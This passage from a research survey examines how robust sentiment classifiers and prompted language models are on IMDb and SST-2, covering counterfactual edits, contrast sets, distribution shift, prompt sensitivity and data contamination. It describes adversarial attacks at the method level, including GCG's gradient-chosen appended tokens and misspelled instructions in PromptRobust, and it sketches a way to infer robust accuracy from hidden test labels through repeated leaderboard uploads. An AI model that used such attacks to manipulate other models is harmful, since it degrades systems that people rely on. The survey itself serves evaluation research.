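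The workers changed the sentiment of reviews in other ways besides swapping adjectives. One changed the description of the world of Atlantis from "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Another put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to make praise sarcastic. Two workers seldom changed the same places in a review. Their edits overlapped by 25.5% on average, and by only 16.2% for the longest reviews, so each revision is one of many possible ones.

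The table shows accuracy on the 488 test reviews before and after rewriting. The SVM (support vector machine) gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, and the Bi-LSTM is an LSTM that processes the text in both directions.

| Model and number of original training reviews | Originals only: original test | Originals only: revised test | With revisions added: original test | With revisions added: revised test |
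|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, 1,707 | 80.0% | 51.0% | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Bi-LSTM, 1,707 | 79.3% | 55.7% | 81.5% | 92.0% |
| BERT, 1,707 | 87.4% | 82.2% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| BERT, about 19,000 | 93.2% | 88.3% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The SVM does no better than guessing on the revised reviews because most of their words come from the originals, and many of those words still count towards the old label. BERT's accuracy falls by only about five points, compared with about 80 under TextFooler's attack on IMDb. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the workers revised the reviews without seeing a model's answers, which TextFooler uses to choose its edits.

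The high scores after training on revisions are less impressive than they look, because revised reviews are evidently easier to classify. An SVM trained only on revised reviews scored 91.2% on other revised reviews, while one trained on originals scored 80.0% on originals. The gap is probably due to workers often using the same plain words. "Great", "best" and "amazing" are among the most frequent insertions in reviews made positive. BERT could also distinguish revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. A classifier trained on these revisions therefore learns some of the paid workers' editing habits as well as how people praise films.

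Kaushik and colleagues took their 2,500 reviews from IMDb's official training set, so most IMDb classifiers train on the 488 original reviews in their test set. Training on nearly the same text with the opposite label would probably lower a classifier's score on the revised reviews, so anyone reusing the test needs to remove the originals from the training data first.

### Contrast sets written by researchers

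Gardner and colleagues wanted researchers who knew a dataset well to write the edits. They define a contrast set as a group of texts close to one test example, usually with a different label. They score a model by its consistency, the share of sets in which it gets every text right, including the original. They built contrast sets for ten datasets. For IMDb, they wrote one new edit of each of the 488 test reviews that Kaushik and colleagues had used. Three people spent about 70 hours on these and 100 validation reviews, or roughly seven minutes per review. They worked without seeing a model's predictions, which might have biased their edits towards that model's quirks.

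| IMDb | Original reviews | Edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% |
| People | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The human evaluators were members of the research team who had not written the edits they judged, and they saw at least 100 pairs. Their steady accuracy suggests that the edited reviews were clear and correctly labelled, and that BERT's 9.6-point drop was due mostly to weaknesses in the model.

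BERT's consistency was 77.8%, meaning that it classified both versions of a review correctly in 77.8% of pairs and failed the other 22.2%. It got 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited reviews wrong, which adds up to 22.0%, so nearly every failed pair contained only one error. (The 0.2-point gap may mean that one of the published figures comes from a slightly different run or set of reviews.) Because the two versions have opposite labels, a single error means that BERT gave the same answer to both, and it did this on about a fifth of the reviews.

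The researchers' edits seem to have been harder than the workers'. Gardner and colleagues say they used the same BERT setup and training data as Kaushik and colleagues, and their score of 93.8% on the original reviews suggests they used the version trained on 19,000 reviews. That version lost 4.9 points on the workers' revisions, about half the drop on the researchers' edits. With 488 reviews, though, chance alone might produce a gap about as large as the one between the two scores on edited texts.

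IMDb was one of the easiest of the ten datasets. By comparison, consistency on a test of English grammar was only 17.3%. IMDb may be easier partly because reversing a whole review takes many changes, which often add strong words. In one contrast set, a "promising" premise became "perfect" and "copious" gags became "hilarious". A classifier that only counts words of praise would follow that edit. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, likewise criticize minimal edits for leading to "simplistic changes". They had a language model write looser versions of reviews with a chosen sentiment, and in some settings these worked better as training data than the handmade revisions.

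Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a low score on a contrast set reveals a fault in the model, but a high score doesn't rule faults out, because the set covers only the edits that someone thought to write.

Testing a particular ability takes less work with templates. CheckList, the toolkit that AdvGLUE drew on, supplies short sentences whose label follows from the pattern. If a model fails on many sentences built around "not", the problem is probably negation, whereas a failure on a review with six changes doesn't show which change caused it. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's negation templates are similar. However, template sentences don't read much like reviews, so a model may also fail because of their style.

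### Words that predict the label without giving an opinion

A shortcut is a feature that predicts a review's label without expressing the opinion the label is supposed to record. Kaushik and colleagues found that an SVM trained on the original reviews used "horror" as a strong sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Horror films in the sample presumably got worse reviews, but calling a film "horror" isn't a complaint. The workers left such words alone when they reversed a review's sentiment, so "horror" appeared about equally often with both labels in the combined training data and no longer helped predict the label.

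To test how well the rest of a review predicts its label, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the passages that the workers had edited and trained models on the remaining text. On intact test reviews, the SVM reached 57.8% accuracy and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%, so the remaining text carried some information about the label. BERT reached only 49.2%.

A rating written in the text is a harder case. One worker had to change "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10" along with the review's wording. The number does express the writer's opinion, but IMDb's labels come from star ratings, so a classifier can predict the label almost directly from the number without understanding the rest of the review. That doesn't help it classify reviews without a rating. SST-2's labels come from people who read the sentence, so a number in the text can't reveal the label as directly.

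In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the search for shortcuts. They showed a language model unlabelled training texts and asked it for surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false. They then used statistical tests on 5,000 texts per dataset to find the patterns associated with one label, and retested those patterns on held-out texts. The ten highest-scoring patterns for each dataset were all lists of sentiment words or phrases.

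| | SST-2 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a text | 19 tokens | 231 tokens |
| Share of texts with the relevant label that match a pattern | 1% to 3% | 6% to 49% |
| Patterns tested on BERT | 5 | 8 |
| Patterns on which BERT relied | 0 | 0 |

The datasets differ mainly in how often the patterns occur. An IMDb review is about twelve times as long as an SST-2 sentence, so it is more likely to contain a word like "bad". The strongest SST-2 pattern, which matches phrases such as "not enough" and "too much", was right every time but matched only 0.8% of negative texts, or about six texts in the held-out data. The descriptions of the patterns also need checking against the code. One IMDb pattern is described as finding "favorite" near a negation, but it accepts the letters "no" anywhere in the review, even inside "know", so it matches nearly every review that contains "favorite".

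To test whether BERT relied on a pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model remove the listed words while keeping the sentiment, then measured how far BERT's probability for the associated label moved. It moved by an average of 0.26 percentage points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDb. They overstate this result in an appendix, where they conclude that the models "have learned to ignore" these correlations. If an edit replaces "terrible" with a synonymous phrase, a steady prediction shows that BERT handles paraphrases, but BERT may still use "terrible" when it appears, as a good sentiment classifier should. Their main text gives the better explanation, that sentiment words go with the label because they are what the task measures.

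The experiment therefore found no shortcuts in BERT, but it didn't rule them out. It covered one BERT model per dataset and 13 patterns, none of which involved genre or written ratings. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that their method can't detect a bias in topic or style that can't be expressed as a simple true-or-false rule. The tiny average shifts don't contradict TextFooler's success, because an attacker selects the few edits that work.

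Kaushik and colleagues tested whether shortcuts fail outside the original dataset. They trained some models on 3,400 original reviews and others on a mix of originals and revisions totaling 3,400, then tested both on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter messages. The models trained on the mix did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT gained 5.1 points on Amazon, 3.6 on Twitter and 4.1 on Yelp. Both training sets were the same size, so the gains came from the revisions and not from extra data.

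### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

A distribution shift is a difference between the texts a model trained on and those it is later used on. Tests of distribution shift use unedited texts. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models on SST-2 and tested them on IMDb, then did the reverse. They thought this was closer to real use than testing on adversarial examples, which they called "often disconnected from real-world performance concerns". In the table below, word2vec and GloVe are two ready-made sets of word vectors.

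| Model | Trained on SST-2: SST-2 | Trained on SST-2: IMDb | Trained on IMDb: IMDb | Trained on IMDb: SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts only | 80.6% | 73.9% | 85.9% | 78.3% |
| LSTM, word2vec | 87.5% | 78.0% | 89.9% | 63.7% |
| LSTM, GloVe | 87.4% | 82.1% | 91.3% | 79.9% |
| Convolutional network, word2vec | 85.3% | 81.0% | 91.0% | 83.0% |
| BERT Base | 91.9% | 87.5% | 91.8% | 87.6% |
| BERT Large | 93.6% | 88.3% | 92.9% | 88.6% |
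| RoBERTa | 95.6% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 91.0% |

For the older models, test accuracy on the dataset they were trained on is a poor guide to accuracy on other datasets. The LSTM with word2vec, trained on IMDb, came within two points of BERT Base on IMDb but was 24 points behind on SST-2. Switching to GloVe word vectors recovered 16 of those points. Among the pretrained models, BERT Large lost about as much accuracy as BERT Base on the new dataset, while RoBERTa lost less, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to its larger and more varied pretraining data.

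Whether transfer to IMDb or to SST-2 looks harder depends on the baseline. BERT Large trained on SST-2 scored 5.3 points lower on IMDb than on SST-2, while BERT Large trained on IMDb scored 4.3 points lower on SST-2 than on IMDb. Transfer to IMDb looks harder by this comparison, but the two test sets aren't equally difficult. Compared with a BERT Large trained on the target dataset, the transferred model was 4.6 points behind on IMDb and 5.0 behind on SST-2, which makes transfer to SST-2 look harder. This second baseline is more useful for a robustness claim because it shows how much of the loss better training data could have prevented.

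Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT, trained on IMDb, scored 92.07% on IMDb and 87.84% on SST-2, almost the same as the 2020 results for BERT.

Hendrycks and colleagues also gave SST-2 classifiers text from outside film reviewing, such as news and picture captions. A two-label classifier must still label such text "positive" or "negative", but its confidence ought to drop. They chose a confidence threshold that flagged 95% of the outside texts and counted how many real SST-2 sentences it also flagged. Averaged over five sources of outside text, the share of SST-2 sentences wrongly flagged was 92.2% for the LSTM with word2vec, 33.0% for BERT Base and 43.0% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa, which transferred best between the film datasets, was therefore worse than BERT at detecting texts that belonged to neither.

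### Why the swap is a narrow test

SST-2 and IMDb both consist of English film reviews, and both leave out the middle of the sentiment scale. If a classifier trained on one performs well on the other, that is little evidence that it would also work on complaints to a bank or posts about an election.

The swap is also hard to interpret because three things change at once. Hendrycks and colleagues describe SST-2 as "pithy expert" reviews and IMDb as "full-length lay" ones, so the length and the type of reviewer change, and so does the source of the labels. BERT's four-point loss could come from any of these changes, and any part that comes from the labels isn't a failure to understand the text.

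Results on other test sets hint that a change of subject lowers accuracy less than a change in the kind of text. Ravuru and Srivastava's IMDb classifier scored 91.41% on Yelp reviews, less than a point below its score on film reviews, but 78.95% on tweets. Yelp reviews cover restaurants and other businesses, but like IMDb reviews they come from the public and carry the writer's own star rating. These results are from a single training run, though, and the BERT that Kaushik and colleagues trained on 3,400 original reviews lost about five points between IMDb and Yelp, so the amount of training data may matter as well.

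Researchers could separate the causes by going from SST-2 to IMDb in steps, with new labels for some IMDb texts:

- From SST-2 to single sentences taken from IMDb reviews, with labels from paid readers. Here the main change is the author.
- From those sentences to whole IMDb reviews, again with labels from readers. Only the length changes.
- From readers' labels to the writers' own ratings of the same reviews. Only the source of the label changes.

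Some distribution shifts are too mild to test robustness much. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained BERT Base on Yelp reviews of American restaurants, it scored 90.8% on other American restaurants and 92.0% on Japanese ones. But on Amazon reviews, BERT generalized poorly from baby clothing to music. The loss a paper reports under "distribution shift" can therefore be small or large depending on which pair of datasets it uses.

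### GLUE-X and BOSS

Two benchmarks from 2023 use a larger collection of datasets instead of a single pair. GLUE-X trains models on eight datasets, all from GLUE, and tests them on 16 others, according to the survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024). SST-2 is GLUE's only sentiment task, so it must be the training set for the sentiment part. A model trained on SST-2 is then tested on several new kinds of text instead of one, so it is less likely to do well just because two datasets happen to be similar.

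BOSS covers five tasks, including sentiment analysis and the detection of abusive language. Each task has one large training dataset and three test datasets from other sources, making 20 datasets in all. For sentiment, the training data are Amazon reviews, so a model sees opinions about many kinds of products before the test. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) presents BOSS as an attempt at a "more challenging and holistic" test than its predecessors. The SST-2 and IMDb swap leaves little room for improvement. RoBERTa scored only 1.5 points lower on IMDb when trained on SST-2 instead of IMDb, so a better method could hardly stand out.

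BOSS includes DynaSent, a dataset of examples deliberately collected because ordinary sentiment models would get them wrong. A low score on DynaSent may mean that the model handles unfamiliar text badly, or only that the sentences are difficult for any model, including one trained on similar sentences. As with BERT Large above, a score from a model trained on DynaSent would help to distinguish these explanations.

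*Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) reports that models that did well on their home data in BOSS also tended to do well elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that home accuracy doesn't reliably predict accuracy under a shift. These findings can both be true. In the table from Hendrycks and colleagues, the better pretrained models were better on both datasets, but the LSTM with word2vec was a clear exception, of a kind that would be easy to miss in a positive correlation across many models.

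All these tests depend on knowing what a model was trained on. Researchers who fine-tune BERT at least know which sentiment dataset they used, but they often have to guess what a large language model saw when it was trained on much of the web. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) simply states the assumption that its test sets are unlike the models' training data.

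*aiXamine* (2025), a system for testing language models, uses 9,592 sentences derived from the SST-2 development set, some with archaic words such as "doth" for "do" and others paraphrased into a different style. The development set has 872 sentences, and 9,592 is exactly 11 times that, so there are probably 11 versions of each sentence. The style changes but the film and the original label stay the same, so a drop in accuracy is much easier to explain than one between SST-2 and IMDb. But the test depends on the paraphrases keeping their sentiment, and a model that has memorised the originals may still recognise them.

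## Language models that classify from a prompt

Most of the classifiers described so far learned sentiment from labelled reviews and could return only "positive" or "negative". A general language model such as GPT-4 can do the task without that training. A user writes an instruction and adds the review, and the model writes a reply. Researchers call the instruction and any worked examples the prompt, which is "few-shot" if it includes examples and "zero-shot" if it doesn't.

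Classifying from a prompt adds two ways to get a wrong score. Rewording the instruction can change the model's answer even when the review stays the same, and the program that converts the model's free text into a label can assign the wrong one.

### Finding the label in the reply

In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on SST-2. They used ten minimal prompts, which present the sentence without explaining the task, and ten instruction prompts, which state the task and the permitted labels. They scored the answers in two ways. The first method searches the generated text for the label words and accepts a label if it is the only one there. The second ignores the generated text and picks whichever of "positive" and "negative" the model gives a higher probability as the next word.

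The table shows average accuracy for LLaMA-3.1-8B, a model from Meta. The instruction-tuned version has had extra training in following instructions.

| Model and scoring | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, generated text | 4.1% | 72.7% |
| Base model, probabilities | 69.2% | 85.4% |
| Instruction-tuned model, generated text | 14.2% | 91.3% |

Guessing between two balanced classes would give an accuracy of about 50%. The model scored 4% mostly because it gave no label and wrote something else, such as more description of the film. Comparing the two labels' probabilities always produces a label, but Pecher and colleagues found that both probabilities are often tiny under minimal prompts, so the choice between them can be close to random.

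Across the ten wordings of the instruction prompt, the base model's accuracy on generated text had a standard deviation of 21 points, compared with 1.3 points for the instruction-tuned model. A paper that reports large "prompt sensitivity" on SST-2 may therefore have measured mainly how the model responds to unclear prompts. However, with probability scoring, clearer instructions lowered the accuracy of the smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B base model from 82.6% to 77.6%.

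### Consistent and wrong

Consistency across prompts is the share of texts on which a model gives the same answer under every version of the prompt. It does not measure accuracy, because it compares the model's answers with one another and not with the labels. For example, a model that answers "positive" for a scathing review under 24 different prompts is perfectly consistent on that review but wrong every time.

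Pecher and colleagues tried a published method for steadying a model's answers, which adds a long row of "unknown word" tokens to the prompt. With this method and probability scoring, the LLaMA-3.2-3B base model scored 50.92% under all twenty prompts. That is 444 of the 872 development sentences, exactly the number of positive ones, so the model almost certainly answered "positive" to everything.

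### IMDb reviews in 24 versions of a prompt

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that consistency comes by itself once a model has mastered a task. They tested nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 100 examples from each of six datasets, including IMDb. Each example appeared in 24 versions, which combined:

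- two wordings of the instruction
- two or four worked examples
- no noise, another character such as a tab in place of each space, or random 70-character strings at both ends
- two temperatures (the temperature sets how much chance enters into the model's choice of words)

An example counts as consistent only if all 24 answers agree. On IMDb, the models' accuracy was between 95% and 97%, and their consistency was between 81% and 94%. For comparison, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated a random baseline of 33% to 54%, which is the chance of being right 24 times in a row if the probability of each right answer equals the model's accuracy. An accuracy of 95.5% gives 0.955²⁴ = 33%, and 97.5% gives 54%.

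This baseline is too easy to beat because it assumes that a model's errors are independent and that every review is equally hard. A model that misjudges the same four of 100 reviews in all 24 versions has 96% accuracy and 100% consistency. If its 96 errors in 2,400 answers each fell on a different review, its consistency would be only 4%. The observed consistency shows that errors cluster on certain reviews, which would be expected if some reviews were ambiguous or mislabeled, even if the model had no special stability.

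The main evidence for the broader claim is a regression across all models and datasets, in which accuracy explains 92.4% of the variance in consistency. The datasets range from IMDb, where average accuracy was 97%, to the graduate-level questions of GPQA, where it was 45%. Most of the correlation probably comes from these differences between tasks. Among the nine models on IMDb, accuracy varies by two points while consistency varies by 13, so accuracy is not much help in choosing the most consistent model.

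Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also report a pair of models that doesn't fit this pattern well. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but their consistency was 78% and 56%, respectively. Their appendix includes results from an earlier benchmark of questions about tables. On one of its datasets, FinQA, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had the lowest performance of 14 models, at 4%, and the highest robustness, at 63%. That benchmark measures robustness by how little a model's score on each question varies, so a model that always scores zero on a question counts as robust on it.

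So the results support the narrower claim that models tend to answer more consistently on tasks that are easy for them. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues go further and suggest that high accuracy may show a model is ready for reliable deployment. But the least consistent model on IMDb changed its answer at least once on 19 of the 100 reviews. Some of those changes may have been trivial, because the comparison ignored only differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces, so an added full stop would apparently have counted as a different answer.

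They tested no deliberate attacks and say that their conclusions may not extend to such attacks. Older results on fine-tuned models suggest that the conclusions don't extend that far. BERT classified more than 90% of IMDb reviews correctly, but it misclassified most of those after TextFooler altered them.

### Attacks on the instruction

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, turned seven attacks on the instruction instead of the review. DeepWordBug, for example, changed "Determine" to "Qetermine", while the attack based on CheckList added a random string of letters and digits. One altered instruction then applied to all 872 SST-2 development sentences. Zhu and colleagues measured the damage as

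performance drop rate = 1 − accuracy with the altered instruction / accuracy with the original

| Model (2023 or earlier) | Average drop rate on SST-2 |
|---|---|
| UL2 | 3% |
| Flan-T5-large | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 24% |
| Llama 2, 13B, chat version | 24% |
| Vicuna, 13B | 83% |

Vicuna's 83% drop rate is too large to come from misread sentences alone. If an altered instruction made a model guess, the model would still be right about half the time, so its drop rate could not exceed about 50%. Vicuna must often have given no usable label or reversed its answers.

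The damage was also uneven. Instructions altered by TextBugger lowered accuracy by an average of 25% across models, with a standard deviation of 39 points. That is close to the 43 points that would result if a quarter of the altered instructions had destroyed accuracy completely and the rest had done nothing. A typical altered instruction therefore probably did little harm, while a few did a great deal.

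Attacking GPT-4 directly would have cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues reused instructions they had made to attack ChatGPT. They write that GPT-4 was more robust than ChatGPT to these instructions in all tasks, but their figures for SST-2 show the opposite. Reused attacks are usually weaker than direct ones, so the 24% figure may also understate GPT-4's vulnerability. Adding worked examples lowered the average drop rate on SST-2 from about 30% to 23%.

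### Attacks on the sentence

*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE's human-filtered sentences. It also introduced AdvGLUE++, which the researchers built by running five word-level attacks against three open language models. The paper's description of this process doesn't mention a human check like AdvGLUE's.

| SST-2 sentences | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Originals of the AdvGLUE sentences | 84.2% | 87.4% |
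| AdvGLUE | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| AdvGLUE++, made against Alpaca | 64.9% | 77.2% |
| AdvGLUE++, made against StableVicuna | 70.6% | 78.6% |
| AdvGLUE++, made against Vicuna | 72.9% | 84.6% |

*DecodingTrust* concludes that AdvGLUE++ is harder than AdvGLUE, which is true of the average over all tasks. GPT-4 averaged 78.2% on AdvGLUE and 55.6% on the AdvGLUE++ texts made against Alpaca. On SST-2, however, both models did better on AdvGLUE++, so anyone citing the paper for sentiment needs the SST-2 column rather than the average.

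AdvGLUE's sentences also seem harder than usual before anyone alters them. GPT-4 scored 87.4% on the originals above, but 94.4% on the whole SST-2 development set in another of the paper's experiments. Because AdvGLUE is made of successful attacks, it probably contains many borderline sentences.

In another test, the researchers warned the model that an adversary might have altered the text and told it to ignore such changes. On AdvGLUE's SST-2 sentences, the warning raised GPT-4's accuracy from 69.9% to 75.1% but lowered GPT-3.5's from 62.6% to 58.7%. Across all tasks, it also raised the share of GPT-3.5's replies that contained none of the permitted answers from 2.1% to 9.8%. GPT-3.5 often replied that the sentence was jumbled or unclear. GPT-4 rarely did that, but sometimes answered "neutral". Both kinds of reply count as errors, even though some attacked texts are jumbled or unclear and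 "neutral" may be a reasonable label for a lukewarm sentence.

*DecodingTrust* also rewrote the development set in ten ways, from ordinary misspellings to Shakespearean and biblical paraphrases. The rewrites and the original make 11 versions, which probably explains why aiXamine has 9,592 sentences. On the looser biblical paraphrases, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 83.1%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 88.7% to 63.1%.

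These results describe models from 2023, but the test material was still in use in 2025. *Decomposed Trust* (November 2025) used the SST-2 part of AdvGLUE++ to check whether compressing a language model makes it less robust. Some research on changes to the prompt has moved to harder tasks. *Brittlebench* (March 2026) uses six multiple-choice benchmarks and neither SST-2 nor IMDb. For typing errors, it reports a rank correlation of 0.82 with zero-shot prompts and 0.95 with few-shot prompts, apparently between the order of the models before and after the change. Worked examples seem to keep the ranking of models more stable there, much as they reduced the damage from prompt changes in PromptRobust.

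### IMDb in HELM

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), usually called HELM, tested many models on a wide range of tasks and used IMDb for sentiment. It included edits that should not change the answer, such as misspellings, lower case, contractions and extra spaces. It also used the IMDb contrast sets, whose edits should reverse the answer.

HELM's robustness score counts a review as correct only if the model classifies every version of it correctly. GLM, a 130-billion-parameter model, lost only 1.7% under edits that preserve meaning. Babbage, a small OpenAI model, had 52% accuracy, which is close to guessing, but only 8.6% robustness.

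*Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking* (2023) applied HELM's settings to IMDb, including the contrast sets, with five worked examples in each prompt. GLM's largest drop under any of the changes was 2.1%, so even the reversed reviews in the contrast sets may have had little effect on a strong model of that period.

### Model size and added text

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) asked whether larger language models are harder to attack. They fine-tuned their models to return a label directly, so the output needed no parsing, but each input still began with an instruction. Their main attack, GCG, appends ten tokens to the text. It looks for tokens that increase the error by using the model's gradients, which indicate how each possible change would affect it.

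The review itself stays intact, so a reader can usually still tell what its writer thought. Howe and colleagues checked a random sample of the attacked texts by hand. In one IMDb example, a variant that inserts the tokens near the end of the review adds the gibberish "badly\\\Built production masterpiece" to praise for *Mr. Bean*. The review is still clearly positive.

On IMDb, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model, with 7.6 million parameters, and less than 20% of the time against the largest, with about 12 billion. The smallest model's lower clean accuracy (86.1%, compared with 95.5%) doesn't explain the gap, because the attack success rate excludes examples the model misclassified before the attack. Larger Qwen2.5 models also seemed more robust on IMDb.

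The pattern didn't hold for every task. On spam detection, making a Pythia model over 50 times larger increased the attack's success rate. The spam results also seem to weaken the claim that robustness comes with mastery. The smallest and largest Pythia models classified at least 98% of the emails correctly on this easy task, yet GCG could still reach a 50% success rate with a tiny fraction of the computation used to pretrain the model.

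The large model's IMDb figure of under 20% also depends on the strength of the attack. Howe and colleagues chose a different attack strength for each task to keep the success rates away from 0% and 100%, and they found that success rises smoothly as the attacker uses more computation.

### Reviews the model may have seen before

IMDb has been public since 2011 and the treebank since 2013, so the web text used to train a language model may include both, along with their labels. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) tests for this directly by asking the model to pick the exact dataset text from five options: the original, three paraphrases by GPT-4, and "none". According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 each chose the original IMDb text more than 80% of the time, compared with 25% by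 chance.

This is strong evidence that the models could recognise the reviews, but weaker evidence that they had memorised them. Three of the options come from the same language model, so the odd punctuation and spelling of an amateur's review may stand out. The quiz also doesn't test whether a model remembers the label, though a model could have learned the text from the Internet Movie Database itself, where a review normally appears with its star rating.

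*Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) describes a different test, which gives a model the name of the dataset and the opening of an example, then asks it to complete the example. A correct continuation is harder to explain without memorization, but the experiments used only ten examples from each part of a dataset. There seems to be no published test of either kind for SST-2.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that contamination is unlikely to explain their results, because the models were consistent across 24 versions of the instruction and did not favour any one of them. But they did not paraphrase the reviews, so a model that had memorised a review's label could repeat it under every instruction, which would raise both accuracy and consistency.

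An altered copy of a memorised review can still be informative, depending on the edit and the answer.

| What changes | If the answer is right | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the instruction | The model may be repeating a remembered label | The new instruction defeated both reading and memory |
| The review's wording, but not its sentiment | The review may still be recognisable | The model failed on the new wording, even if it knew the original |
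| The review's sentiment | The remembered label no longer helps, so the model probably read the edit | The model may have repeated the old label |

Reviews edited to reverse their sentiment therefore give the best evidence that a model bases its label on the text, but only if the edited versions are not in its training data. The contrast sets for IMDb have been public since 2020, so new edits would be safer.

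Contamination also makes comparisons between original and altered texts harder to interpret. If GPT-4 had memorized some SST-2 sentences, part of its 11-point drop on biblical paraphrases could occur because the paraphrases don't match the memorized text, rather than because the model handles the style poorly.

### When nearly every answer is right

Wrong labels limit the accuracy a model can reach by judging reviews correctly. In Northcutt and colleagues' check of the 25,000 IMDb test reviews, readers clearly rejected 173 labels and could not agree on another 552. A model that judged every review as careful readers do would be marked wrong on the 173 and perhaps half of the 552, and score about 98.2%. If it were marked wrong on all 725, it would score 97.1%. Wrong labels that the check missed could lower both figures.

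The nine models in the February 2026 study scored 95% to 97%, and were therefore within about three points of what a perfect reader might get. On 100 reviews, that gap is about three reviews, so one or two doubtful labels could decide which model comes first, even ignoring chance. Gardner and colleagues' human evaluators scored 94.3% on IMDb originals, so a model can already match the labels more often than people do. A score of 99.5% would not be better evidence of understanding, because the model would have to agree with labels that most readers reject, perhaps by memorising them or finding clues to the star rating that readers overlooked.

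When scores are near the ceiling, clean accuracy can still separate a working classifier from a broken one and reveal an instruction that stops the model from giving readable answers. Consistency has an advantage there because wrong labels can't lower it, since it doesn't use labels. The gap between 81% and 94% consistency could reflect a real difference between models with almost the same accuracy. But some of the changed answers will be on reviews that human readers also disagree about, and a change on those isn't necessarily a mistake.

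## Using the GLUE development set as a test set

Many of the SST-2 scores in the earlier sections come from GLUE's 872 development sentences. GLUE also has 1,821 test sentences, but they come without answers. According to the documentation of MindSpore, a machine-learning library, GLUE's test file has a single column, for the sentence. On Hugging Face, from which many researchers download datasets, every test sentence has the label −1, a placeholder for the hidden answer. albertvillanova, in *Incorrect test set labels for RTE and CoLA datasets via load_dataset*, reports the same placeholder for every GLUE task except MRPC, a paraphrase task. A program that compares a classifier's answers (0 for negative, 1 for positive) with −1 will mark every answer wrong.

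Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, present a defence that rewrites a text before it reaches the classifier. They report SST-2 results on the development set (which they call the validation set) because the test set "is not available publicly". Zhao and Mao (2022), in *Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Perspective for Adversarial Robustness*, list 872 as the size of SST-2's test set. Outside robustness research, *EmbBERT* (2025), a paper on very small language models, uses the development set as the test set for all GLUE tasks and cites earlier work that did the same.

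Using the development set as a test set is harmless if its sentences resemble the test sentences, nobody has used it to choose the model, and its 872 sentences are enough for the comparison. Even then, a better test set may be available.

### Why a score from the website is not enough

GLUE's website returns a single percentage for all 1,821 test sentences. Researchers running an attack need the label of each sentence to tell which ones the model already gets wrong and when the attack has succeeded.

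With only two labels, there is a way around this. The program can try to change the classifier's answer on every sentence, whether or not that answer was right. The researchers then upload the original answers, followed by a second version in which they reverse the answer wherever the attack succeeded. If *A* and *B* are the numbers of correct answers in the two uploads and *F* is the number of reversed answers, then

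sentences right before and after the attack = (*A* + *B* − *F*) / 2

Suppose the classifier got 1,700 sentences right, the attack changed 1,130 of its answers, and the second upload had 730 right. The classifier kept 650 of its 1,700 correct answers, a robust accuracy of 35.7% over the whole test set.

None of the papers discussed so far seems to have tried this, and it would be slow. The website accepts two uploads a day, according to Wang and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues compared seven models under five attacks, and doing the same through the website would take 42 uploads, or three weeks.

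### How hidden the labels are

Wang and colleagues list four GLUE tasks with private test labels: CoLA, MNLI, QQP and WNLI. They got the labels for the first three from the datasets' creators, and for WNLI they used new examples that its creators shared privately. SST-2 is not on the list. Socher and colleagues had released the treebank in 2013 with its training, development and test splits, and its two-class test set has 1,821 sentences, the same number as GLUE's SST-2 test set.

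The GLUE and Stanford test sets very probably contain the same sentences, since both come from the treebank and are the same size, as are the two development sets. Equal sizes don't prove this, though, and there seems to be no published line-by-line comparison. Anyone making one would first have to convert the Stanford text to lower case, because Socher and colleagues restored the capitals and GLUE's version lacks them. In *Confusion regarding the label of the test dataset*, abdullahalzubaer asks about the −1 labels and quotes a GLUE test sentence that begins "lathan and diggs have considerable personal charm". Finding it in Stanford's test set would be some evidence of a match, but the other 1,820 sentences would still need checking.

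If they all match, anyone can look up the hidden labels. Gupta and colleagues' reason for using the development set would then apply only to GLUE's file, since the labels would be available elsewhere. GLUE's SST-2 ranking would also depend on teams choosing not to look them up.

The GLUE version of SST-2 comes without test labels, but the download may also include the original Stanford release, which has them. MindSpore's documentation shows a folder named "original" inside the unzipped download, and the name suggests that it holds that release.

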